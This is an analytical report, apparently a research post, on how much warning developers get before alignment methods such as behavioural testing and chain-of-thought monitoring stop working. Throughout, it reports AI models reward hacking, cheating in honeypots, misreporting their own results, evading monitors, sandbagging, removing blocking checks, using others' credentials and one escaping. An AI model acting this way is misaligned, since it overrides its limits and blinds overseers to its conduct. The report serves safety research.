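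On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described reviews that a model must pass before internal deployment and again before external deployment. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow releases, but doesn't say by how many days. The first review is important because OpenAI now keeps frontier training environments off the live internet, while a model deployed internally may have wider internet access as well as access to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. After internal deployment, OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

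OpenAI also built a system that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. In September, staff took about two and a half hours after the alert to stop the escaped model. They probably spent most of that time deciding what to do, which a faster shutdown system would not shorten.

### Where in the cycle a fix is cheap

The developer can apply a fix quickly if it doesn't require repeating a long run. To compare the options, suppose pretraining runs last seven months and a new one starts every four months, close to the estimates above, and the other delays are the same as in the worked example. The developer notices the fault by month 3, has a fix or corrected training data at month 7, and needs one more month to finish and check the model.

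| Where the fix goes in | What it can change | When the repaired model is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the model, such as a filter or a return to an earlier version | What the model gets to do, but not its aims | Month 3, within days of detection |
| Post-training of the next update | Habits and skills that post-training can reshape | Month 8 |
| The last tenth of a pretraining run already under way | Some of what the model learns from its data | Month 9 to 13 |
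| The start of the next pretraining run | Any part of the data or the network's design | Month 15 to 19 |

Overlapping runs help in the third row. If a run starts every four months, one also reaches its last tenth every four months, so corrected data never waits longer than that. If the method fails at month 12, as in the example with a four-month doubling time, data added late would usually arrive in time, but a fix needed from the start of training would always be too late. The third row depends on a result that Tice and colleagues got in small models, and adding data late would not help with a fault in the network's design.

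Within post-training, a fix takes the least compute when it is applied to the last checkpoint without the fault. A developer can also look for faults in small runs before committing to a large one. While its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold in August, OpenAI used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.

OpenAI's two stage reviews come late by this measure. Pretraining is over by the time a model is ready for internal use, so if a review uncovers a fault in the base model, OpenAI can block the model but cannot easily repair it. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September concerns reinforcement learning, which also follows pretraining. The easiest time for a developer to correct the data is in the weeks before a pretraining run begins. By then the developer would need to have found the fault in an earlier model, diagnosed it and prepared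 the new data.

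## How far apart have capability milestones been?

In the worked example, the precursor appears at a time horizon of two hours and the alignment method fails at 16 hours. OpenAI's o3 reached a two-hour time horizon in April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to an estimate METR added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026.

Anthropic had Mythos by February 2026, so the gap was 10 to 13 months, depending on whether it is measured to when the company had the model or to when outsiders learned how capable it was. On the example's schedule, a developer who noticed a precursor when o3 came out would have had time for one repair attempt, possibly two.

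### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of a task, P(t) is the chance that the agent completes it, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which P is one half. The exponent b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the ratio mentioned earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos an 80% horizon of four hours, which would then match a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

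The curve averages over tasks with very different results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore be reliable at a particular skill, including a dangerous one, well before we would expect from its overall horizon.

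METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and publication can take longer. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but METR didn't publish its time horizon until 4 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon about twice as long, also came out in February. Anyone relying on METR's chart therefore learned how capable GPT-5.2 was only around the time the next leading model came out.

### The date of each doubling

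In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on 228 tasks, up from 170. The first three estimates below come from that revision, and the fourth comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Each date is the model's release date, except the last, which is the date METR published its estimate.

| Level | Model that reached it | Estimated horizon | Date | Time since previous level |
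|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | February 2025 | |
| 2 hours | o3 | 121 minutes | April 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | November 2025 | 7 months |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 | 2.5 months |
| 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | May 2026 | Up to 3 months |

Doublings took from seven weeks to seven months, so an average rate can be a poor guide to how long the next one will take. A developer who noticed a precursor at four hours in November 2025 and took eight months to respond would have had a fix in July 2026, at least two months after models passed 16 hours.

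Progress used to be slower. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the four doublings from there to one hour took almost two years. The next three and a half doublings, from one hour to 12 hours, took less than a year.

The difference is probably larger than those figures suggest, because of the kink in the scale described earlier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models in 2023 and 2024 were progressing through the easier range. All the levels in the table are above that range, where equal multiples represent roughly equal steps in difficulty.

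### Why estimates of the doubling time differ

METR's own figures range from 89 days to more than six months.

| Models included | Old task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (interval 162 to 223) | 196 days, using old scores for the earliest models |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The rate increases down each column because progress has sped up. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around when reasoning models appeared in 2024. The commonly cited figure of about four months is close to METR's estimate for 2023 onwards on the new tasks.

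The new tasks also gave faster growth rates. They lowered METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. The choice of tasks affects the measured gap between individual models too. On the old tasks, the horizon slightly more than doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, from 138 minutes to 289. On the new ones it rose by about half, from 214 to 320.

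METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was too uncertain to decide between the two rates. Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, so its predicted horizon is about seven hours if horizons double every 196 days and just under ten if they double every 89 days. METR estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains both predictions.

The fastest rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about tenfold a year from the January revision, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer raise that share quickly. METR's later measurements have not yet shown a slowdown. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November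 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

Epoch AI's capabilities index gives another estimate of the doubling time. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, Epoch estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so these rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively. The rule is based on models that METR had already measured, so this is only partly an independent check.

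Four months seems the most reasonable single figure for planning. But a cautious developer would also check its plan against the 89-day rate, which allowed only one attempt in the worked example.

### Where the measurements become unreliable

METR warns that its 2026 task set gives unreliable figures above 16 hours because the best models now complete most of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the other 26 take.

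The uncertainty can be larger than the lead time. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The gap in the worked example was 12 months at the same rate.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its human timings. METR treats these timings as exact, although some people failed the tasks they tried and nobody completed some of the tasks. Counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

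This need not affect lead time, because an error that shifts every horizon by the same factor leaves the number of doublings between a precursor and a failure point unchanged. It does matter if a developer sets the failure level on other grounds, such as a judgement that monitoring will fail once models can do a full day's work. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's strongest testers tended to do the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and bias the doubling time.

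Reward hacking is harder to correct for. METR checks the runs for it, and human reviewers decide how to rescore those in which the model cheated. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored the cheating, and called none of them robust. A developer that needed a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its lead time could not have got one from METR. Reward hacking is itself an alignment problem, so a misaligned model can make it harder to tell how soon an alignment method will fail.

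### Benchmark tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can infer almost nothing about AI's wider effects from METR's measurements, because METR chose unrealistic tasks that a computer can score and timed a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. If that is right, the doubling time is a better guide to other abilities than the horizon.

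The November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models still did worse at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so abilities that are hard to check may improve more slowly.

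Naam objects that benchmark horizons are far longer than those inside the companies. He calculates that agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is only about nine minutes for real research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

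Success rates on longer tasks suggest faster growth. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In both months, doubling the task length lowered the success rate by about ten points. The rise of 22 or 23 points is therefore equivalent to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, or one every three and a half months.

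That is a crude estimate, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. It also covers a longer period and lower success rates than Naam's figures, so both may be right. Agents could be improving faster at completing tasks some of the time than at completing them nearly every time. If so, a precursor that developers first notice when it occasionally succeeds might take longer to become reliable enough to be dangerous than the benchmark trend suggests.

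### Hacking and other abilities

The clearest interval between two danger levels comes from OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first time it had given a model that rating for hacking ability. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, just under seven months and three other main models later. The February rating was a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have been less capable than the rating implies, and the real interval may have been shorter. Either way, the first attempt in the worked example, which takes up to eight months, could have finished too late.

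More models soon followed Astra, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report as rating both Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, so its release begins another interval between milestones.

The UK AI Security Institute uses a finer scale, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Within 2026, the best models went from finishing half of the steps on average to finishing all of them in at least one attempt. Comparing an average with a complete attempt may make the change look larger than it was. The test also cannot measure further progress once a model completes it.

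Scores on academic benchmarks have also risen, in some cases close to the maximum. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it rose from about 10% to 25%. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a version that Epoch AI had corrected since then. For GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores 25%, Epoch AI lists scores from 35% for Claude 2 to 87% for Grok 4.

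| Measure | Lower level | Higher level | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating for hacking ability | High, February 2026 | Critical, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | 7 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5%, January 2025 | 25%, later in 2025 | Under a year |
| FrontierMath, all problems | 10%, January 2025 | 25%, later in 2025 | Under a year |
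| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5%, July 2025 | 98%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 35%, July 2023 | 87%, July 2025 | 2 years |

These intervals are less useful for planning than the time horizons, because how long a benchmark takes to saturate depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are about equally hard, the score can stay near zero while models improve a great deal, then rise quickly. A developer who used such a score as a precursor would get no warning before it started rising and very little time afterward.

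### Steady progress or jumps

Only one of the ten intervals in the two tables of milestones was as short as OpenAI's average of seven and a half weeks between releases. That interval was o3's doubling of the time horizon, one of four such doublings in the tables.

However, most jumps can't show up in this count. Evaluators usually measure a model when it comes out, so the shortest interval they can observe is the time between two releases. The size of the gain from a single release is more informative. On METR's new tasks, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 each doubled the previous record. In the worked example, a release like that would cover a third of the gap between the precursor and the failure point.

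Opus 4.6 did better than forecasters expected. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median prediction of about 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks, and Mythos passed 15 hours by May.

A model can be a jump on one measure and close to the trend on another. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles and games, called the model "a meaningful step change". On Epoch's broader index, OpenAI's figures show growth only slightly faster than the existing trend. An index that averages many abilities will smooth out a sudden gain in one of them, but that one gain could be enough to make an alignment method fail.

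Unreleased models may also fill some of the gaps. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos. METR studied the company's internal work for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Three internal models finished training between July and October 2026, roughly one a month, so Anthropic could have measured a precursor several times while outsiders saw a single jump. Some of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with rivals, as Naam points out, so the 1.9 does not apply to the whole industry.

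None of the levels in this section is the point at which an alignment method fails. Sixteen hours and Critical are levels that evaluators can measure or that a company has chosen, and chain-of-thought monitoring could fail well before or after a model reaches either. That depends more directly on how much a model can work out without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, whereas a forecast using data up to April had predicted that this horizon would pass seven minutes by 2028.

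## Do warning signs appear before an alignment method fails?

The worked example assumed that a precursor appears three doublings of the time horizon before the alignment method fails. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubt that developers can rely on any such gap. If they are right about a particular method, a fast response won't help, because developers will see no sign of trouble until it fails.

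### Three cases

When an evaluation finds no precursor, developers treat a certain amount of further scaling as safe. To keep coverage continuous, they have to run the next evaluation before they use that amount up. This assumes that a measurable precursor exists and that evaluators will detect it before the dangerous capability emerges. Barnett and Thiergart describe one case in which both assumptions hold and two in which the approach fails. The last column of the table adds what each case implies for a developer.

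| Case | What happens | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | An evaluation detects the precursor, and the developer adds protections before the dangerous capability emerges | The schedule is adequate |
| Evaluations too infrequent | The gap is smaller than expected, and the dangerous capability emerges before the next evaluation | More frequent testing would help |
| No warning period | The dangerous capability emerges without the expected precursor, or at the same time as it | More frequent testing would not help |

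The safety buffers in company frameworks assume the first case. The third can arise when a common cause produces both abilities. For example, a better way of prompting a model might improve its results on the precursor task and the dangerous task at the same time. Models also learn from examples and feedback while they work, so one that narrowly fails every test of a component skill could look safe and still pick up the missing skills during a task. The fine-tuning alarm described earlier resembled this third case, because it usually went off at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour it was meant to predict.

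An evaluator who first finds the precursor and the dangerous capability in the same evaluation cannot tell whether the precursor appeared two months earlier or on the same day. Testing checkpoints saved since the previous evaluation could settle this, if the developer kept them.

Barnett and Thiergart show that a precursor might not come first, but they do not estimate how often that happens. They also claim, more specifically, that misalignment is harder to forecast than misuse.

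### Why misalignment is harder to forecast

Misuse evaluations have a clear standard, which is that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding harmful uses for a model. Developers can give evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this standard, and they note that a leak of the model's weights would remove these advantages. But the standard can be met in principle, and a developer surprised by a new ability can still decline to release the model.

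A misaligned model may be much better at using its abilities than evaluators are at drawing them out. Evaluators also need to know what the model is inclined to do in situations nobody has tried. Barnett and Thiergart call these inclinations propensities and say that researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring them. It's also unclear what the precursor of a propensity would be. A test can show that a model has partly learned a skill, but a model that will sabotage its developers only once it expects to succeed may give no partial demonstration beforehand.

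A misaligned model might also do badly on the precursor test on purpose (sandbagging). Developers can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of the skill until it shows what it can do. That works for known kinds of software flaw, but not for a kind of attack no human has thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

These arguments are about methods that judge a model by its observed behaviour. Developers can now also read much of a model's reasoning, which is how they found the first signs that behavioural tests were becoming less reliable.

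### Behavioural testing

The warning sign for behavioural tests is evaluation awareness. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says his organisation, Apollo Research, first saw it arise unprompted in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, the model wrote that the situation could be a test of its loyalty to its main goal.

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported a much larger figure. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one experimental OpenAI reinforcement learning run. A developer who tested only before and after a run like that would have seen a tenfold increase from one test to the next.

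Hobbhahn thinks capability training caused that rise, while in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the awareness seems to have come mostly from alignment training. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 by a different procedure, and its evaluation awareness reached a similar level. Apollo and OpenAI removed examples that mentioned evaluation from the data for a short alignment training run, but awareness still rose during the run. Hobbhahn concludes that any developer who trains modern models with reinforcement learning should expect evaluation awareness. Later evidence from China is consistent with this. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

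The September 2025 work also contained the first clear report that models' awareness of being evaluated was distorting results. When the researchers removed passages about evaluation from a model's reasoning, covert behaviour (actions the model concealed) became more common. Inserting such passages from other transcripts made it less common. Both effects were partial. Hobbhahn suggests that a model may still partly recognise an evaluation after the visible passages are deleted. The report came about seven months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

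Suppose a model misbehaves at rate q when it does not recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a fraction a of its tests, the measured rate is q(1 − a), and dividing it by (1 − a) gives the true rate. The correction is negligible if the model recognises 2% of its tests. At 20.6%, the true rate is 1.26 times the measured rate, an error most developers could tolerate. At 80%, it is five times the measured rate. Developers can't make this correction if the model recognises tests without writing that it has, because they then don't know a.

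Models' awareness of being tested also slows the response to warning signs. Hobbhahn says that good evaluations now take much longer to build because evaluators have to make the model believe the scenario. In one test, the evaluators wanted to tell OpenAI's o4-mini about its successor, but the model would not accept that anything called o4 or o5 existed and expected GPT-5 to come next. They had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's mistaken beliefs.

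By March 2026, Apollo and OpenAI had stated in a joint post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. In June, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposed simulating how a new model would have handled real conversations, with identifying details removed. Scenarios drawn from real use should be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

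### What models think a test is for

In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test, Respecting Warnings, checks whether an agent heeds a warning it comes across during a task. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

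| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Success at respecting warnings | Lower for all six models, by 10.2 to 37.4 points | Higher |

Here the models behaved worse in the test than afterwards, so a developer who relied on the test would have been too pessimistic. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards.

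The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was measuring. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the genuine warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also tried telling the models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating an incorrect one lowered it substantially.

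These results weaken the simple model above, since recognising a test does not by itself make a model behave well. But they also show how scores can improve without any improvement in real use. Suppose a model guesses the purpose correctly in 40% of attempts and wrongly in the rest. At the success rates above, it passes 38% of the time. If its successor guesses correctly in 80% of attempts, it passes 54% of the time, even if it treats real warnings exactly as before. The evidence covers six models and one test, and the test cases only approximately match real ones.

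A small experiment a week later found something closer to the traditional worry. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot where it could cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. With one added sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The sentence mentions behaviour as well as testing, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the stated purpose is what matters.

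Fable 5.2 had also cheated in almost none of the environments in a wider benchmark, and its average was about 10%, against about 30% for the next-best model. peralice first thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. A closer reading showed that in some runs the model had given a false account of the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, the change happened between two consecutive versions, and the first visible sign was an unusually good score.

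### Weakened or failed

A weakened method gives less accurate results, but well-behaved models still tend to get better results than badly behaved ones. Once a method has failed, its results no longer distinguish the two. As of early December 2026, the published evidence supports the claim that behavioural testing as a whole has weakened, but not that it has failed.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, is the latest account. Infobae reports OpenAI's view that each generation of models is better at recognising tests, so a test environment that was realistic for one may look artificial to the next. Stronger models more easily notice invented data, inconsistent tool responses, and obstacles that seem to have been put there to provoke a particular reaction. Even simulations built from real conversations, the fix proposed in June, have this problem if the simulated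 tools respond inconsistently. OpenAI accepts that it may therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use.

Tests still catch many faults. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large computing budget to search for them. According to Infobae, the agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking them, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. These findings show that the audits work to some extent, but not how many faults they miss.

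Models may also hold back on tests of dangerous capabilities, which would make precursors harder to measure. OpenAI's biological tests showed little overall change between GPT-6 Astra and the new GPT-6.2 models, with slightly lower scores on one group of tests and slightly higher scores on a harder group. But the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some tests and held back. Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement, and two leading experts separately judged the model weak at coming up with threats. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie their decisions to risk thresholds that evaluations inform, so sandbagging could distort those decisions.

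Until recently, developers assessed their own alignment tests. On 13 November, the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Researchers published a warning about chain-of-thought monitoring before anyone had measured a decline. In mid-2025, Korbak and colleagues called the method a new and fragile opportunity. The co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. The warning was a forecast based on how models work, and it included no threshold at which the method would become unreliable.

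On 5 March 2026, OpenAI published a baseline for one possible warning sign, a model's ability to control its own reasoning text. According to *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026), the company tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with a simple instruction about how to write the reasoning. The models mostly could not comply. OpenAI took this as a sign that monitoring remained viable, since a model that cannot control its reasoning text cannot easily use it to mislead a monitor.

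Later models did much better on tests of this kind. The figures below come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* and cover reasoning of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The dates for the first two models are approximate.

| Model | Date | Tasks in which the model controlled its reasoning as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | Between March and June 2026 | 1.7% |
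| GPT-5.6 Sol | By June 2026 | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 60.9% |

On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the first clear loss of reliability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, meaning that the model's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour that a monitor could use. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI measured a drop both when testers left the model alone and when they gave it an incentive to evade the monitor.

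The control figures were a real warning sign, but a late one. A developer on the worked example's three-month schedule would have found nothing alarming in March, a clear rise in June and a less monitorable model in September. Five months of diagnosis, repair and checking, starting in June, would have ended in November, two months after Astra's release.

Monitoring can also weaken when a model becomes able to do more work without writing it down, because the monitor then has less to read, whether or not the model is trying to hide anything. This may partly explain why monitorability fell even when nobody encouraged evasion. Astra's estimated time horizon without written reasoning was already well past the 2028 level in the forecast mentioned earlier. Someone who planned around that forecast would have expected more than a year of additional warning.

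A developer's choice of design can also remove the written reasoning that monitoring relies on. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by the use of looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computing between one written word and the next. The experts' main concern was that other companies would adopt the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They did not think the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning much harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

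Nobody could detect a change like that by extrapolating a capability trend. The developer would know months ahead because it has to plan a pretraining run, but outsiders might not learn of the change until release day. For them, it resembles the third of Barnett and Thiergart's cases.

OpenAI has fairly good but limited evidence that the method has weakened rather than failed. According to its safety overview for Astra, the findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen no sign of steganography, the hiding of one message inside another ordinary-looking one, and infers that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra caused about half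 as many serious misalignment flags, according to Financial Express. These last two results are subject to the problems with tests and simulations described above.

The decline continued after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi, says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, and shows more signs of evaluation awareness. thezvi accepts that, for now, monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects the reasoning to soon have little value where it matters most. *Astra is hard to monitor* says it is very likely that the method will be unable to do its current job within a year. OpenAI is investigating other techniques, including activation monitoring, which examines the network's internal states instead of its text.

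Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI should provide an outside view. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four claims it will test is that the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable.

### Forecasting an ability during training

In both histories above, people recognised the signs as they appeared but did not predict when the loss of reliability would follow. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests whether researchers can predict the timing of such changes, at least for a simple ability in very small models.

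Howe trained 30 tiny transformers with identical settings but different random starting points, and recorded when each developed induction and when it developed its precursor, the previous-token head. Induction is the ability to predict that if one item followed another earlier in a text, it will do so again when the other item reappears. The previous-token head is a component that attends to the item just before the current one, and researchers already knew it was a building block of induction.

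The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The precursor came a median of 975 steps earlier, a warning time equal to about 15% of the training before the ability appeared. The runs developed the precursor in almost exactly the same order as they developed the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). An alarm based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived.

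An alarm that always goes off would also precede every event, so Howe trained 15 further models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, and five had too few layers. The alarm went off in none of them. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the precursor was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was blocked. Requiring a behavioural sign at the same time as the precursor removed these false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in that language.

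For the blind tests, Howe publicly committed to the forecasting rule before training any of the new models. The forecast interval contained the time when the ability emerged in ten out of ten runs on a wider model and nine out of ten on a new language. But the rule was fragile. It assumed a fixed number of steps between the precursor and the ability, and halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, made that gap 2.27 times as long. A rule based on proportion worked better. Across 80 runs, the precursor appeared a median of 84% of the way to the ability's emergence, and the new rule succeeded in five out of five runs in a third blind test.

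Howe also checked public checkpoints from three families of larger models and found that the precursor appeared first in all three. For induction, at least, there was a warning period.

The preprint acknowledges several obstacles to using this alarm on leading models. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor component, and finding one is a separate research problem. A frontier developer trains one large model at a time and has no blocked runs for comparison, though it could in principle make some. Any change in training that alters the pace of learning can break the calibration, and nobody knows why the proportion is 84% or whether it holds for other abilities. A different alarm, which required no knowledge of the mechanism, looked very promising in earlier experiments but failed its confirmation test.

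Even if the proportion carried over, the warning would be short. In a seven-month pretraining run, an ability that emerged at the end would show signs about five weeks earlier, and one that emerged in the third month would show them about two weeks earlier. That is enough time to stop the run but far too little to fix the problem.

### The intervals so far

The table counts months from the first sign of each problem. Where the date of the sign is uncertain, it gives a range.

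| Method and first sign | First reported loss of reliability | Interval | Time to early December 2026 without a reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing: unprompted awareness in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | September 2025 | 7 months | 21 months |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring: the published warning, mid-2025 | September 2026 | About 14 months | About 17 months |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring: measured rise in control, March to June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 6 months | 5 to 9 months |

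The intervals to the first loss of reliability are short. Seven months is about as long as the gap between OpenAI's two danger ratings for hacking, and in the worked example it leaves time for one repair attempt if the developer notices the problem quickly. Two to six months may not be enough even for that. The 14-month interval is longer only because it starts from a prediction. A developer acting in mid-2025 would have had to rely on an argument, with no measurement to support it.

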